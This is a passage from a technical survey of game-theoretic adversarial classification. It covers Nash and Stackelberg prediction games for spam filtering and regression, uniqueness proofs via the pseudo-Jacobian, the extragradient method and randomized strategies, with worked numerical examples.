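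Korpelevich's 1976 extragradient method corrects this. The players find the look-ahead point where the ordinary step would take them, compute the gradient there, and use it to move from their starting point. In the example, the look-ahead point is $(1,\,0.5)$ and the players move to $(0.75,\,0.5)$. After ten such moves, the distance has shrunk to 0.35.

Brückner and colleagues use a version that chooses its own step lengths:

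1. From $u$, take an ordinary gradient step, return to the nearest permitted point if the step leaves the permitted set, and call the resulting direction $d$.
2. Go part of the way along $d$ to a look-ahead point $\bar u$, shortening the step until the gradient at $\bar u$ still clearly favours going in the direction $d$.
3. Go back to $u$ and move against the gradient $g(\bar u)$ until reaching the plane that passes through $\bar u$ at right angles to $g(\bar u)$.
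4. Return to the nearest permitted point if necessary, and repeat.

This works if $g$ is monotone, meaning that $(g(u)-g(v))^T(u-v)\ge 0$ for all pairs of actions. Together with the variational inequality, monotonicity implies $g(\bar u)^T(\bar u-u^*)\ge 0$, so the equilibrium lies on the plane or behind it. The current point lies in front, so projecting it onto the plane brings it closer to the equilibrium.

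As *Revisiting Extragradient-Type Methods* (2024) notes, the basic extragradient method needs two gradients per round, while ordinary gradient descent needs one. For monotone problems in general, it is only guaranteed to converge slowly, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of rounds.

Both methods made training much slower. The line search on $G$ usually needed only a few rounds, but each contained several optimisation problems, and the total time was up to 150 times that of the corresponding ordinary classifier. The extragradient method had quick rounds but often needed several thousand of them, and Brückner and colleagues found no clear winner on speed. The advantage of the Nash filters over ordinary ones also shrank as the training set grew.

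### Players who randomise

Real attackers often randomise, as when malware authors pad their code with random strings or spammers add random dictionary words. Security researchers had suggested that defenders randomise too, since an attacker who doesn't know the exact classifier has to make more changes to be sure of evading it. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, added both kinds of randomisation to the Nash prediction game. Each player chooses the parameters of a probability distribution and then draws an action from it. At an equilibrium, neither player can lower its expected cost by changing only its own parameters.

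In their main example, the learner is a linear SVM whose weights follow a normal distribution, and the generator draws each changed data point from a separate normal distribution. Both players choose the means and standard deviations of their distributions. The generator's loss is the hinge loss with the label reversed, so the generator benefits from errors on both classes. It is closer to a strict adversary than to the merged sender of the spam game, who wants legitimate mail to arrive.

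Randomising doesn't guarantee an equilibrium here, because the players can choose only from one family of distributions, a restriction that *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) also notes. Rota Bulò and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if the parameter sets are compact and convex, the expected costs are continuous, and each expected cost is quasi-convex in the player's own parameters, which rules out separate valleys. The SVM example meets these conditions. A normally distributed weight equals its mean plus its standard deviation times a standard normal number, so it is linear in the two parameters, and averaging over the random number preserves the convexity of the cost.

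For uniqueness, their theorem adds two requirements. The expected penalties must be strongly convex, and the curvature of the players' own costs must be large compared with the influence that each player's choice has on the other's gradient. Averaging over a normal distribution makes the hinge loss smooth enough, but a standard SVM adds an unpenalised constant to every score, so the penalty isn't strongly convex and the theorem doesn't apply. Rota Bulò and colleagues could have removed the constant or penalised it slightly. They kept the standard SVM and argued that insisting on uniqueness can be harmful because it may require stronger penalties, which restrict either the learner or the simulated attacker. That choice gives up the fourth assumption, and with it the argument that each side can predict the other's move.

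In their cost formulas, a larger standard deviation always raises a player's own expected cost, whatever the other player does, so at an equilibrium each player picks the smallest spread allowed. The players therefore randomise only because the game requires a minimum variance, which in the experiments was 0.001 for each feature of an attack and 0.000001 for each weight of the classifier. The learner gains nothing from hiding the classifier in this calculation, since a player at a Nash equilibrium takes the opponent's behaviour as given. The forced noise in the data may still help, because it raises the learner's expected cost when the classifier relies on a few heavily weighted features.

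Rota Bulò and colleagues compared the randomised SVM with an ordinary SVM, the Nash SVM and a minimax SVM trained against feature changes. The tasks were telling handwritten digits apart (1 from 3, and 6 from 7), filtering spam, and finding malware among about 12,000 PDF files. They set each classifier to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless items and measured how many attacks it caught as the attacker made larger changes. When the attacker changed nothing, all four performed about equally well on digits and spam.

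Under attack, the randomised SVM roughly matched the Nash SVM on 1 against 3, and the minimax SVM on 6 against 7. On spam, only the randomised and minimax classifiers were more robust than the ordinary SVM. Both spread their weights more evenly, so the attacker had to change more words. The PDF results were similar, except that these two classifiers caught slightly fewer unmodified attacks.

The attacker in these tests knew the classifier perfectly and made the most damaging change within a fixed limit. Minimax training is designed for such an opponent, but the Nash SVM depends on the assumption that both sides move simultaneously, which this attacker breaks. The Nash SVM's poor results on spam are therefore better evidence of how it performs when a filter leaks than of how it would perform against senders who can't see it. The tests don't isolate the effect of randomising either, because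 the two Nash classifiers also differ in the generator's loss and in the constant added to the score. Rota Bulò and colleagues leave open how the robustness relates to the use of distributions.

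## When a Nash prediction game has exactly one equilibrium

A prediction game can meet the conditions that guarantee a Nash equilibrium and still have more than one. This can happen even in a game with a single email that both players want delivered.

### One message, three equilibria

Consider an invented game with one legitimate message, a newsletter whose style is a single number $x$. Negative values stand for a chatty style and positive values for a formal one, and the original newsletter has $x=0$. The filter has one weight $w$, so the newsletter's score is $wx$. With the logistic loss and both regularisation parameters at 0.25, the costs are

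$$\theta_{-1}=\log(1+e^{wx})+\tfrac{0.25}{2}\,w^2,\qquad \theta_{+1}=\log(1+e^{wx})+\tfrac{0.25}{2}\,x^2.$$

Both players want the newsletter to arrive, so both want a negative score. This requires $w$ and $x$ to have opposite signs, but neither player cares which one is positive.

Let $\sigma=1/(1+e^{-wx})$, the slope of the loss at the current score. For any regularisation parameters, setting each player's derivative to zero gives

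$$\rho_{-1}\,w=-\sigma x,\qquad \rho_{+1}\,x=-\sigma w.$$

Each cost is strongly convex in the player's own action, so the solutions of these two equations are exactly the equilibria. Substituting one into the other gives

$$\rho_{-1}\rho_{+1}\,w=\sigma^2 w.$$

At an equilibrium, either $w=x=0$ or $\sigma=\sqrt{\rho_{-1}\rho_{+1}}$. In the second case $w$ and $x$ have opposite signs, so the score is negative and $\sigma$ is below ½, which requires $\rho_{-1}\rho_{+1}<\tfrac14$. Conversely, whenever the product is below ¼, some negative score gives $\sigma$ this value, and two equilibria have that score, one with $w$ positive and one with $w$ negative. The game therefore has three equilibria if $\rho_{-1}\rho_{+1}<\tfrac14$ and one otherwise.

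At 0.25 each, the product is 0.0625 and $\sigma$ is 0.25. The score is then $-\log 3$, or −1.099, with $w=-x=\pm1.048$. The costs are:

| $w$ | $x$ | Score | Cost to each player | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | yes |
| 1.048 | −1.048 | −1.099 | 0.425 | yes |
| −1.048 | 1.048 | −1.099 | 0.425 | yes |
| 1.048 | 1.048 | 1.099 | 1.524 | no |

In the last row, each player aims for a different one of the two good equilibria. The filter blocks the newsletter, and each player's cost is more than twice that of doing nothing. Brückner and colleagues warn that such a mismatch can lead to arbitrarily high costs, and weaker regularisation increases the cost of the mismatch here. With both parameters at 0.1, each player's cost is 0.215 at the good equilibria and 2.412 under the mismatch.

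Brückner illustrates the general problem in the thesis by drawing each player's best responses as a curve. The equilibria are the points where the curves cross, and there can be more than one. In the example, the curves cross three times, and one of these equilibria is worse for both players than another.

### The uniqueness theorem

Brückner and colleagues prove that a Nash prediction game has exactly one equilibrium if it meets the conditions for existence and three further ones:

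- The two losses have equal curvature: $\ell''_{-1}(z,y)=\ell''_{+1}(z,y)$ at every score $z$ that can occur.
- The regularisation parameters are large enough:

$$\rho_{-1}\rho_{+1}\;>\;\frac{\tau^2}{\lambda_{-1}\lambda_{+1}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_{-1,i}\,c_{+1,i}.$$

- Either the cost of changing one message doesn't depend on how the generator changes the others, or both players have the same cost factors.

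In the second condition, $\lambda_{-1}$ is the smallest curvature of the learner's complexity penalty in any direction, and $\lambda_{+1}$ is the same for the transformation cost. The squared penalties used so far have $\lambda_{-1}=1$ and $\lambda_{+1}=1/n$, because the transformation cost is an average over $n$ messages. The remaining symbol is half the largest absolute sum of the two losses' slopes,

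$$\tau=\sup\ \tfrac12\,\big|\ell'_{-1}(z,y)+\ell'_{+1}(z,y)\big|,$$

where the supremum covers both labels and every score that the permitted actions can produce.

Brückner and colleagues call equal curvature a crucial restriction. Nash logistic regression meets it because the logistic loss has the same second derivative at $z$ and $-z$, and therefore for spam and legitimate mail. The trigonometric loss has the same symmetry. Squared losses also qualify, even if the players want different scores, since $(z-y)^2$ and $(z-t)^2$ both have a second derivative of 2. But their slopes grow with the score, so $\tau$ depends on how extreme a score the model allows. A learner with a logistic loss and a generator with a squared loss do not meet the restriction.

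The condition on transformation costs holds whenever the generator's cost for each message is based on how far that message moves. It could fail for spammers who produce many messages from one template, because rewriting the template changes all of them at once. When it fails, the theorem covers the game only if the learner and the generator weight every message alike.

### Rosen's condition

The proof treats the data generator as $n$ players, one for each message, who all have the generator's cost function. Because the costs are smooth and convex and the generator can choose each message separately, this larger game has the same equilibria as the original. Write $\phi_i$ for the features of changed message $i$ and $u=(w,\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n)$ for everybody's actions together. The pseudo-gradient stacks the gradients of the players' costs, each taken with respect to that player's own action:

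$$g_r(u)=\big(\nabla_w\theta_{-1},\ r_1\nabla_{\phi_1}\theta_{+1},\ \dots,\ r_n\nabla_{\phi_n}\theta_{+1}\big).$$

The weights $r_i$ may be any positive numbers. They don't affect the equilibria, since multiplying a cost by a positive constant leaves its minimum in the same place.

Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved that every strictly concave game has a unique equilibrium. The players there maximise payoffs. For players who minimise costs, the corresponding requirement is that some fixed choice of weights gives

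$$\big(g_r(u)-g_r(u')\big)^T(u-u')>0\quad\text{for all } u\neq u'.$$

This is the strict form of the monotonicity that the extragradient method relies on, and it rules out a second equilibrium in two lines. If $u$ and $u'$ were both equilibria, the variational inequality would hold at each of them:

$$g_r(u)^T(u'-u)\ge 0,\qquad g_r(u')^T(u-u')\ge 0.$$

Adding the two gives $(g_r(u)-g_r(u'))^T(u-u')\le 0$, which contradicts the condition.

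Brückner and colleagues check the condition through the pseudo-Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of $g_r$. Its entries state how much each player's gradient changes when any player moves. Rosen's condition follows if $J$ is positive definite, meaning that $v^TJv>0$ for every direction $v\neq0$, at every permitted combination of actions. In the newsletter game with both weights at 1, the pseudo-Jacobian at $w=x=0$ is

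$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.5\\0.5&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

Taking $v=(1,-1)$ gives $v^TJv=-0.5$, so the condition fails. The diagonal entries of $J$ come from the players' own penalties, and the off-diagonal entries come from the players' influence on each other. Here that influence is too strong relative to the penalties.

The same test is still standard. Bemporad and Tatarenko (2026), in *Learning Parametric Monotone Games*, compare the role of monotonicity in games to that of convexity in ordinary optimisation. They use a slightly stronger version of the test, in which $v^TJv$ is at least a fixed positive multiple of $\lVert v\rVert^2$. The game then has exactly one equilibrium, even if the players' actions are unbounded.

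### Splitting the pseudo-Jacobian

The theorem's three conditions each deal with one part of $J$. Brückner and colleagues choose the weights $r_i=c_{-1,i}/c_{+1,i}$, which put the generator's concern for each message on the learner's scale, and write $J$ as a sum of three matrices:

$$J=J^{(1)}+J^{(2)}+J^{(3)}.$$

If $v^TJ^{(k)}v$ is never negative for any of them, and always positive for at least one, then $J$ is positive definite.

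**Curvature of the losses.** A direction $v=(v_0,v_1,\dots,v_n)$ changes the filter by $v_0$ and message $i$ by $v_i$. To a first approximation, it changes the score of message $i$ by $v_0^T\phi_i+v_i^Tw$. With equal curvature, the matrix $J^{(1)}$ gives

$$v^TJ^{(1)}v=\sum_i c_{-1,i}\,\ell''_i\,\big(v_0^T\phi_i+v_i^Tw\big)^2\ \ge 0.$$

Here $\ell''_i$ is the shared second derivative at message $i$, which is never negative because the losses are convex. If the two losses had different curvatures $a$ and $b$, the corresponding term would be proportional to $(p+q)(ap+bq)$ instead of a square, where $p$ is the learner's contribution to the change in score and $q$ is the generator's. This product can be negative, for example $-1$ when $a=1$, $b=3$, $p=2$ and $q=-1$.

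This part alone can't establish uniqueness. If the learner shrinks every weight slightly and the generator enlarges every feature in the same proportion, no score changes to first order, and the sum is zero.

**Slopes against penalties.** The matrix $J^{(2)}$ contains the slopes of the losses and the smallest guaranteed curvature of the penalties. Let $s_i=\ell'_{-1}+\ell'_{+1}$ be the sum of the two slopes at message $i$. Then

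$$v^TJ^{(2)}v=\rho_{-1}\lambda_{-1}\lVert v_0\rVert^2+\sum_i\Big(r_i\,\rho_{+1}\lambda_{+1}\lVert v_i\rVert^2+c_{-1,i}\,s_i\,v_0^Tv_i\Big).$$

The penalty terms are positive, but the last term can have either sign. Brückner and colleagues compute the eigenvalues of the symmetric version of this matrix. A shorter way to the same result is to choose the $v_i$ that make the expression as small as possible for a given $v_0$. What remains is

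$$\lVert v_0\rVert^2\left(\rho_{-1}\lambda_{-1}-\frac{\sum_i c_{-1,i}\,c_{+1,i}\,s_i^2}{4\,\rho_{+1}\lambda_{+1}}\right),$$

and this is positive exactly when

$$4\,\rho_{-1}\rho_{+1}\lambda_{-1}\lambda_{+1}>\sum_i c_{-1,i}\,c_{+1,i}\,s_i^2.$$

No $s_i$ exceeds $2\tau$ in absolute value, so the theorem's lower bound on $\rho_{-1}\rho_{+1}$ is enough.

The matrix $J^{(3)}$ contains the penalties' curvature beyond its guaranteed minimum. This surplus is never negative by itself, but the weights $r_i$ multiply different rows of the matrix by different numbers, which can make it negative if changes to one message affect the cost of changing another. It stays nonnegative if the costs are separate, because each weight then only rescales its own message's block, or if the cost factors are equal, because all the weights are then 1. The squared penalties in both Nash filters have no surplus, so $J^{(3)}$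 is zero.

### The flaw in the 2009 proof

Brückner and Scheffer announced conditions for a unique equilibrium in 2009. According to the preprint by Brückner and colleagues, the mathematician Christian Kanzow found an error in the proof in 2010, and he became a co-author of the corrected version.

The original argument split the pseudo-Jacobian into two matrices and showed that every eigenvalue of each had a positive real part. It then concluded that the same was true of their sum. A small example shows why that doesn't follow:

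$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\4&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A+B=\begin{pmatrix}2&4\\4&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

All the eigenvalues of $A$ and $B$ are 1, but those of $A+B$ are 6 and −2.

Even showing that the sum has positive eigenvalues would not have completed the proof. Positive eigenvalues are equivalent to positive definiteness for a symmetric matrix, but a pseudo-Jacobian is usually not symmetric. For example, the matrix $A$ has only positive eigenvalues but is not positive definite, since $v=(1,-1)$ gives $v^TAv=-2$.

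The 2012 proof uses $v^TJv$ throughout. These values add when the matrices do, so if the value is positive for each matrix, it is positive for their sum. Brückner and colleagues describe their earlier claims as "unproven". The error removed the guarantee of a unique equilibrium, but it did not show that games meeting the old conditions have several equilibria.

### Why shared interests need more regularisation

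In the bound, $\tau$ measures how strongly the two players can push a score in the same direction. If their losses are exact opposites, the slopes cancel and $\tau$ is zero, so any positive regularisation suffices. (Two convex losses can be exact opposites only if both are straight lines.) The logistic loss gives different values for the two kinds of mail:

| Losses | Sum of slopes at score $z$ | Half its largest size | Sufficient $\rho_{-1}\rho_{+1}$ with equal cost factors |
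|---|---|---|---|
| Exact opposites | 0 | 0 | any positive value |
| Logistic, spam | $\dfrac{1-e^{-z}}{1+e^{-z}}$ | just under ½ | ¼ |
| Logistic, legitimate mail | $\dfrac{2}{1+e^{-z}}$ | just under 1 | 1 |

Legitimate mail, on which the players agree completely, therefore needs the strongest regularisation. With spam, the players' responses counteract each other. If the filter starts to penalise a word, spammers drop it, and the learner then has less reason to penalise it. With legitimate mail, the responses reinforce each other. If newsletter writers adopt a chatty style, the learner adjusts the filter to accept chatty messages, which gives the writers a reason to become chattier still. The same process could have started with a formal style and led to a different equilibrium.

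A spam version of the one-message game confirms the difference. If the message is spam with original feature 0, the learner's equation changes to $\rho_{-1}w=(1-\sigma)x$, while the generator's stays the same. Substituting the generator's equation into the learner's gives $\rho_{-1}\rho_{+1}w=-\sigma(1-\sigma)w$. The two sides have opposite signs unless $w$ is zero, so $(0,0)$ is the only equilibrium, no matter how weak the regularisation is.

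Bemporad and Tatarenko's work points to the same distinction. They describe a class of games that are always monotone, in which the players' costs can contain a common function and terms where one player's gain is another's loss. The opposed terms can be as large as one likes, but the common function has to be convex in all the actions jointly. The newsletter game has no opposed terms, and both players in effect minimise the same function,

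$$\log(1+e^{wx})+\tfrac{0.25}{2}\,(w^2+x^2).$$

The function is convex in $w$ and in $x$ separately, but not jointly. It has local minima at the two good equilibria and a saddle point between them at $(0,0)$.

For Nash logistic regression in general, Brückner and colleagues simplify the bound to

$$\rho_{-1}\rho_{+1}\ \ge\ n\sum_i c_{-1,i}\,c_{+1,i}.$$

With equal cost factors, the right-hand side is 1, so the condition becomes $\rho_{-1}\ge1/\rho_{+1}$. For the Nash support vector machine the inequality is strict, because the slopes of the trigonometric loss can reach the values that logistic slopes only approach. In most of their experiments, Brückner and colleagues set $\rho_{+1}$ to 8 for logistic regression and 2 for the support vector machine. The guarantee then requires $\rho_{-1}$ to be at least 0.125 for logistic regression and more than 0.5 for the support vector machine.

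The paper also explains the bound in practical terms. The more easily senders can rewrite their mail, the less useful the training mail is for predicting future mail, so a learner should regularise more even without the bound.

The amount of regularisation needed also depends on the cost factors. If there are two messages and both players put weight 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second, the product of the regularisation parameters has to be at least 1.64. If the generator's weights are swapped, 0.36 is enough. When the players care about different messages, each has less influence on the messages that matter most to the other.

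Strong regularisation makes the outcome of the newsletter game predictable, but it also removes the equilibria in which the newsletter clearly passes. Suppose that $\rho_{+1}$ stays at 0.25, since it describes the sender's real costs. The learner can remove the extra equilibria by raising $\rho_{-1}$ to 1, though the theorem's condition requires a value of 4. With either value, the only equilibrium left is $(0,0)$, where the filter ignores the newsletter's style and each player's loss is 0.693.

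### Below the bound

The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the newsletter game it guarantees uniqueness when $\rho_{-1}\rho_{+1}$ is at least 1, but the exact calculation shows that ¼ is enough. Part of the reason is that Rosen's condition has to hold everywhere, including at actions that nobody would choose. With both parameters at 0.7, the game has one equilibrium, but the condition fails at $w=x=1$, where $v=(1,-1)$ gives $v^TJv=-0.06$. At that point the filter gives the newsletter a score of 1 and blocks it, and both players would want to move away.

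Using a single $\tau$ for all mail also makes the condition stricter than necessary. With equal cost factors and squared penalties, the calculation for $J^{(2)}$ only requires $\rho_{-1}\rho_{+1}$ to exceed the average of $(s_i/2)^2$ over the messages. For logistic losses, $(s_i/2)^2$ is below 1 for legitimate mail and below ¼ for spam, so a product of 0.625 is enough if half the training messages are spam.

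Brückner and colleagues used real email to test what happens below the bound. They trained Nash logistic regression on 400 random emails from a commercial provider, with equal cost factors and $\rho_{+1}$ set to 1, 4, 16 or 64. For each value, they tried several settings of $\rho_{-1}$, from twice the bound down to a small fraction of it. They ran the extragradient method from a random starting point until it converged. Then they ran the line search on the Nikaido-Isoda function from another starting point and, after each round, measured the distance between its filter and the one the extragradient method had found. They repeated this ten times per setting.

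When the parameters met the bound, the two methods always found the same filter, to within numerical accuracy. The weights from ordinary logistic regression and the ordinary SVM were between 0.01 and 2 away from the equilibrium. The methods still agreed in every repetition when $\rho_{-1}$ was too small by a factor of up to 4. According to the text, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria when the factor was 8 or 16. The plot's legend lists 16 and 64 for those runs, so it is unclear exactly where above 4 these problems began.

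The newsletter game also has exactly one equilibrium down to a quarter of the theorem's bound. The match with the experiment may be a coincidence, since the experiment used hundreds of messages, including spam.

Restarts can't prove that an equilibrium is unique, and Brückner and colleagues allow that a second one might exist but be hard to find. The equilibrium at $(0,0)$ in the newsletter game shows how that could happen. If the players take turns responding to each other, a tiny departure from $x=0$ roughly quadruples with each full round, and they end up at one of the other two equilibria. An algorithm that imitates such responses would almost never find the middle one. A failed run doesn't prove that there are several equilibria either, because the convergence guarantees for both methods rely on the same condition on the pseudo-Jacobian. Only the runs that approached different equilibria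 are direct evidence of more than one.

All of this assumes that the learner knows the generator's cost function. Bemporad and Tatarenko study the case where the players' costs have to be learned from data, such as observed best responses. They either penalise violations of monotonicity during fitting or build monotonicity into the form of the costs. If the fitted game satisfies the stronger version of monotonicity, it has exactly one equilibrium. They don't assume that the real game is monotone, and they acknowledge that the fit may then be imperfect. Applied to the newsletter game, the method would return a single equilibrium although the real game has three. Bemporad and Tatarenko suggest comparing the predicted equilibrium with the players' actual best responses to it. That check can expose a poor prediction, but it can't show that other equilibria exist, because both players are responding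 optimally at each of the three.

If the learner could show its filter to the newsletter's sender, choosing between the two good equilibria would be easy. The sender has a single best response to each filter and would only need to see whether $w$ was positive or negative.

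## The case for the learner committing first: Stackelberg prediction games

A provider reveals a good deal about its filter just by using it. Brückner and Scheffer point out that a spammer can experiment with the filter and write the next template accordingly. The Nash approach offers no guarantee against such a spammer, because it assumes that neither player has seen the other's move. Brückner and Scheffer therefore let the learner commit first, as a Stackelberg leader, and let senders see the filter before they respond.

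When the learner commits first, the generator's task is easier because it no longer has to guess the filter. The learner therefore doesn't have to trust the generator to find an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, which may have several or none. The model still makes two demanding assumptions, that the generator minimises a cost and that the learner knows that cost.

Some earlier researchers let the data generator commit first. Brückner and Scheffer find this order implausible for spam, because the spammer would have to disclose its new templates before the provider trained the filter, and the provider could then train on them.

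### The bilevel problem

Written out in full, the learner's problem is

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\dot D}\ \theta_{-1}(w,\dot D)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot D\in\arg\min_{\dot D'}\ \theta_{+1}(w,\dot D').$$

The learner's cost forms the upper level, and the generator's minimisation problem, which depends on $w$, forms the lower level.

In the newsletter game, committing first lowers the learner's cost slightly. With both regularisation parameters at 0.25, the learner's best commitment is $w=1.088$ or its mirror image, $w=-1.088$. The sender replies to $w=1.088$ with $x=-1.051$, which gives a score of −1.144. The learner's cost is then 0.4245, compared with 0.4250 at the two good Nash equilibria. The sender's cost falls more, from 0.4250 to 0.4147. The learner gains by choosing a slightly larger weight than at the Nash equilibrium, because the sender then adapts its style further.

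These gains are tiny. The larger benefit is that the players can no longer aim for different equilibria or settle at the poor one, $(0,0)$.

Brückner and Scheffer note that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when all the objectives and constraints are linear, so no known method solves every case efficiently. If the lower level has constraints, the generator's reply may also change abruptly as $w$ changes, and gradient-based methods fail when it does.

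### Ties and the leader's advantage

The bilevel problem includes a maximum because several replies may be equally good for the generator. In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) call a formulation pessimistic if the leader prepares for the most harmful of these replies, and optimistic if the leader counts on the most helpful. Optimism can be reasonable when an attacker moves first by corrupting the training data, because the learner who follows isn't trying to harm anyone. There is less reason for optimism when the follower is a spammer replying to a filter.

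Suppose a spammer can send a short message or one with a large image, and filter A delivers both. The spammer doesn't care which it sends, but the provider's loss is 1 for the short message and 4 for the one with the image. Under filter B, the provider's loss is 2 in either case. The pessimistic leader picks B. Yet filter A and the short message form a Nash equilibrium in which the provider's loss is only 1.

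Pessimism can thus make a leader worse off than it would be at a Nash equilibrium. This can't happen if the generator has exactly one best reply to every filter. Call that reply $b(w)$, let $w^S$ be the filter that minimises $\theta_{-1}(w,b(w))$, and let $(w^N,\dot D^N)$ be any Nash equilibrium. By definition $\dot D^N$ is a best reply to $w^N$, and since there is only one, $\dot D^N=b(w^N)$. Therefore

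$$\theta_{-1}\big(w^S,b(w^S)\big)\ \le\ \theta_{-1}\big(w^N,b(w^N)\big)\ =\ \theta_{-1}(w^N,\dot D^N).$$

The leader could always announce the Nash filter and would then receive the Nash data, so with its best announcement it does at least as well as at the Nash equilibrium. Sometimes it does no better. In the one-message game with spam instead of a newsletter, the leader's best choice is $w=0$, which is also the Nash filter.

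The proof never uses the fact that $w^N$ is the learner's best response, so the same inequality holds for a minimax filter, an ordinary SVM or any other filter, as long as the generator replies optimally to it. It also holds when there are ties, provided they don't affect the learner's cost. But the inequality only compares costs within the model. If the learner is wrong about what the generator wants, the Stackelberg filter may do worse than any of the alternatives.

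### One unknown number per message

Brückner and Scheffer's main theorem replaces the lower-level problem with one equation per message. It requires the quadratic transformation cost from the original model and a generator's loss that is convex and has a continuous slope. Every point in feature space must also correspond to a possible message. Actual word counts don't meet this last condition, so the Stackelberg model must allow fractional word counts, as the Nash model does.

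With the filter fixed, the generator can treat each message separately. For message $i$ it chooses the new features $v$ that minimise

$$c_{+1,i}\,\ell_{+1}(w^Tv,y_i)+\frac{\rho_{+1}}{2n}\lVert v-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2.$$

The first term is convex and the second is strictly convex, so there is exactly one minimum. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$c_{+1,i}\,\ell'_{+1}(w^Tv,y_i)\,w+\frac{\rho_{+1}}{n}\big(v-\phi(x_i)\big)=0.$$

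The difference $v-\phi(x_i)$ must therefore be a multiple of $w$. This makes sense, because a movement at right angles to $w$ would cost the sender effort without changing the score. Writing $v=\phi(x_i)+\tau_i w$ leaves a single unknown number, $\tau_i$. The new score is $f_w(x_i)+\tau_i\lVert w\rVert^2$, and the bilevel problem becomes

$$\min_{w,\tau}\ \sum_{i=1}^n c_{-1,i}\,\ell_{-1}\big(f_w(x_i)+\tau_i\lVert w\rVert^2,\,y_i\big)+\frac{\rho_{-1}}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

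$$\text{subject to}\quad \tau_i=-\frac{n}{\rho_{+1}}\,c_{+1,i}\,\ell'_{+1}\big(f_w(x_i)+\tau_i\lVert w\rVert^2,\,y_i\big)\quad\text{for every } i.$$

With 400 messages in 400 dimensions, the generator's reply shrinks from 160,000 numbers to 400. The inner maximum also disappears, because differently worded messages that have the same optimal features get the same score and so give the learner the same loss.

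A leader takes the term $\tau_i\lVert w\rVert^2$ into account, but a Nash player does not. For example, a sender might have the logistic loss $\log(1+e^z)$, equal cost factors, $\rho_{+1}=1$ and a message that originally scores 2. If $\lVert w\rVert^2=1$, the solution is $\tau=-0.773$, and the score falls to 1.227. If $\lVert w\rVert^2=4$, then $\tau=-0.5$, and the score falls to 0. Large weights make it easier for senders to change their scores, so a leader has a reason to keep the weights small even without the complexity penalty.

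The reduced problem is still not convex in $w$ and the $\tau_i$ together. If the learner's loss has two continuous derivatives and the generator's has three, sequential quadratic programming, a standard method for smooth problems with constraints, can find a point that meets the first-order conditions for an optimum. That point may be only a local optimum, and then the leader is no longer assured an advantage. In the newsletter game, for example, the slope of the leader's cost is zero at $w=0$, but the cost there is 0.693, well above that of the good Nash equilibria.

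### Three kinds of sender

Brückner and Scheffer work through three losses for the data generator, two of which lead back to existing classifiers.

**Worst-case loss.** Here the generator's loss is the negative of the learner's, and both players have the same cost factors. Two such losses can't both be convex unless they are straight lines, so the theorem doesn't apply. The lower level still splits into one problem per message, in which the generator maximises the learner's loss minus the transformation cost. Brückner and Scheffer replace that cost with a fixed limit on how far the generator can move each message. The learner then minimises its largest possible loss within those limits, and with the hinge loss this is a case of Teo and colleagues' SVM for invariances. The limit that matches a given transformation cost depends on the filter, so a fixed limit describes a slightly different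 opponent, although Brückner and Scheffer call the two versions of the inner problem equivalent.

**Linear loss.** If $\ell_{+1}(z,y)=z$, the slope is always 1 and the constraint gives the answer directly: $\tau_i=-n\,c_{+1,i}/\rho_{+1}$. With equal cost factors, every score falls by the same amount, $\kappa=\lVert w\rVert^2/\rho_{+1}$. A learner with the hinge loss wants spam to score at least 1 after the change and legitimate mail to score at most −1. In terms of the original messages, it wants

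$$f_w(x_i)\ge 1+\kappa\ \text{ for spam},\qquad f_w(x_i)\le-(1-\kappa)\ \text{ for legitimate mail}.$$

These are the constraints of the SVM with uneven margins, which Li and Shawe-Taylor had proposed for classifying Chinese documents. For instance, if $\lVert w\rVert^2=2$ and $\rho_{+1}=4$, spam must score at least 1.5 and legitimate mail at most −0.5. As $\rho_{+1}$ grows, $\kappa$ approaches zero and the constraints approach those of the ordinary SVM.

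Brückner and Scheffer explain the wider margin for spam by saying that spam varies a great deal while legitimate mail hardly changes. That explanation doesn't fit this version of the game, in which both kinds of mail move equally far. A sender with a linear loss gains as much from lowering the score of a message that already passes easily as from lowering the score of a blocked one. If the filter's score included a constant that senders couldn't alter, the learner could therefore train an ordinary SVM and then add $\kappa$ to every score.

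**Logistic loss.** With $\ell_{+1}(z,y)=\log(1+e^z)$, the constraint becomes

$$\tau_i\big(1+e^{-f_w(x_i)-\tau_i\lVert w\rVert^2}\big)+\frac{n}{\rho_{+1}}\,c_{+1,i}=0.$$

It is smooth, so standard software can handle it. Unlike the linear version, it barely changes mail that already passes easily. The linear version trained fastest of the game models, which makes sense because its $\tau_i$ are known in advance.

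### The game with squared losses

In the game with numerical predictions, such as an insurance premium or a quality score for wine, the supplier of item $i$ has a target $z_i$ for the learner's prediction $w^Tx_i$, while the true value is $y_i$. The supplier sees $w$ and replaces $x_i$ with the $\hat x_i$ that minimises

$$\big(w^T\hat x_i-z_i\big)^2+\gamma\lVert\hat x_i-x_i\rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is the cost of moving the data.

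Again the best change lies along $w$. Let $p_i=w^T\hat x_i$ be the prediction after the change. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\hat x_i=x_i+\frac{z_i-p_i}{\gamma}w$. Multiplying both sides by $w^T$ gives $p_i=w^Tx_i+\frac{z_i-p_i}{\gamma}\lVert w\rVert^2$, and solving for $p_i$ gives

$$p_i=\frac{\gamma\,w^Tx_i+\lVert w\rVert^2 z_i}{\gamma+\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

The prediction is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the supplier's target. When $\gamma$ is very large, the penalty for changing the features is too high, and $p_i$ approaches $w^Tx_i$. When $\gamma$ is close to zero, there is almost no penalty and $p_i$ approaches $z_i$, unless $w=0$, in which case the features have no influence. For a wine with an honest prediction of 5, a target of 8, $\gamma=1$ and $\lVert w\rVert^2=0.5$, the prediction is 6.

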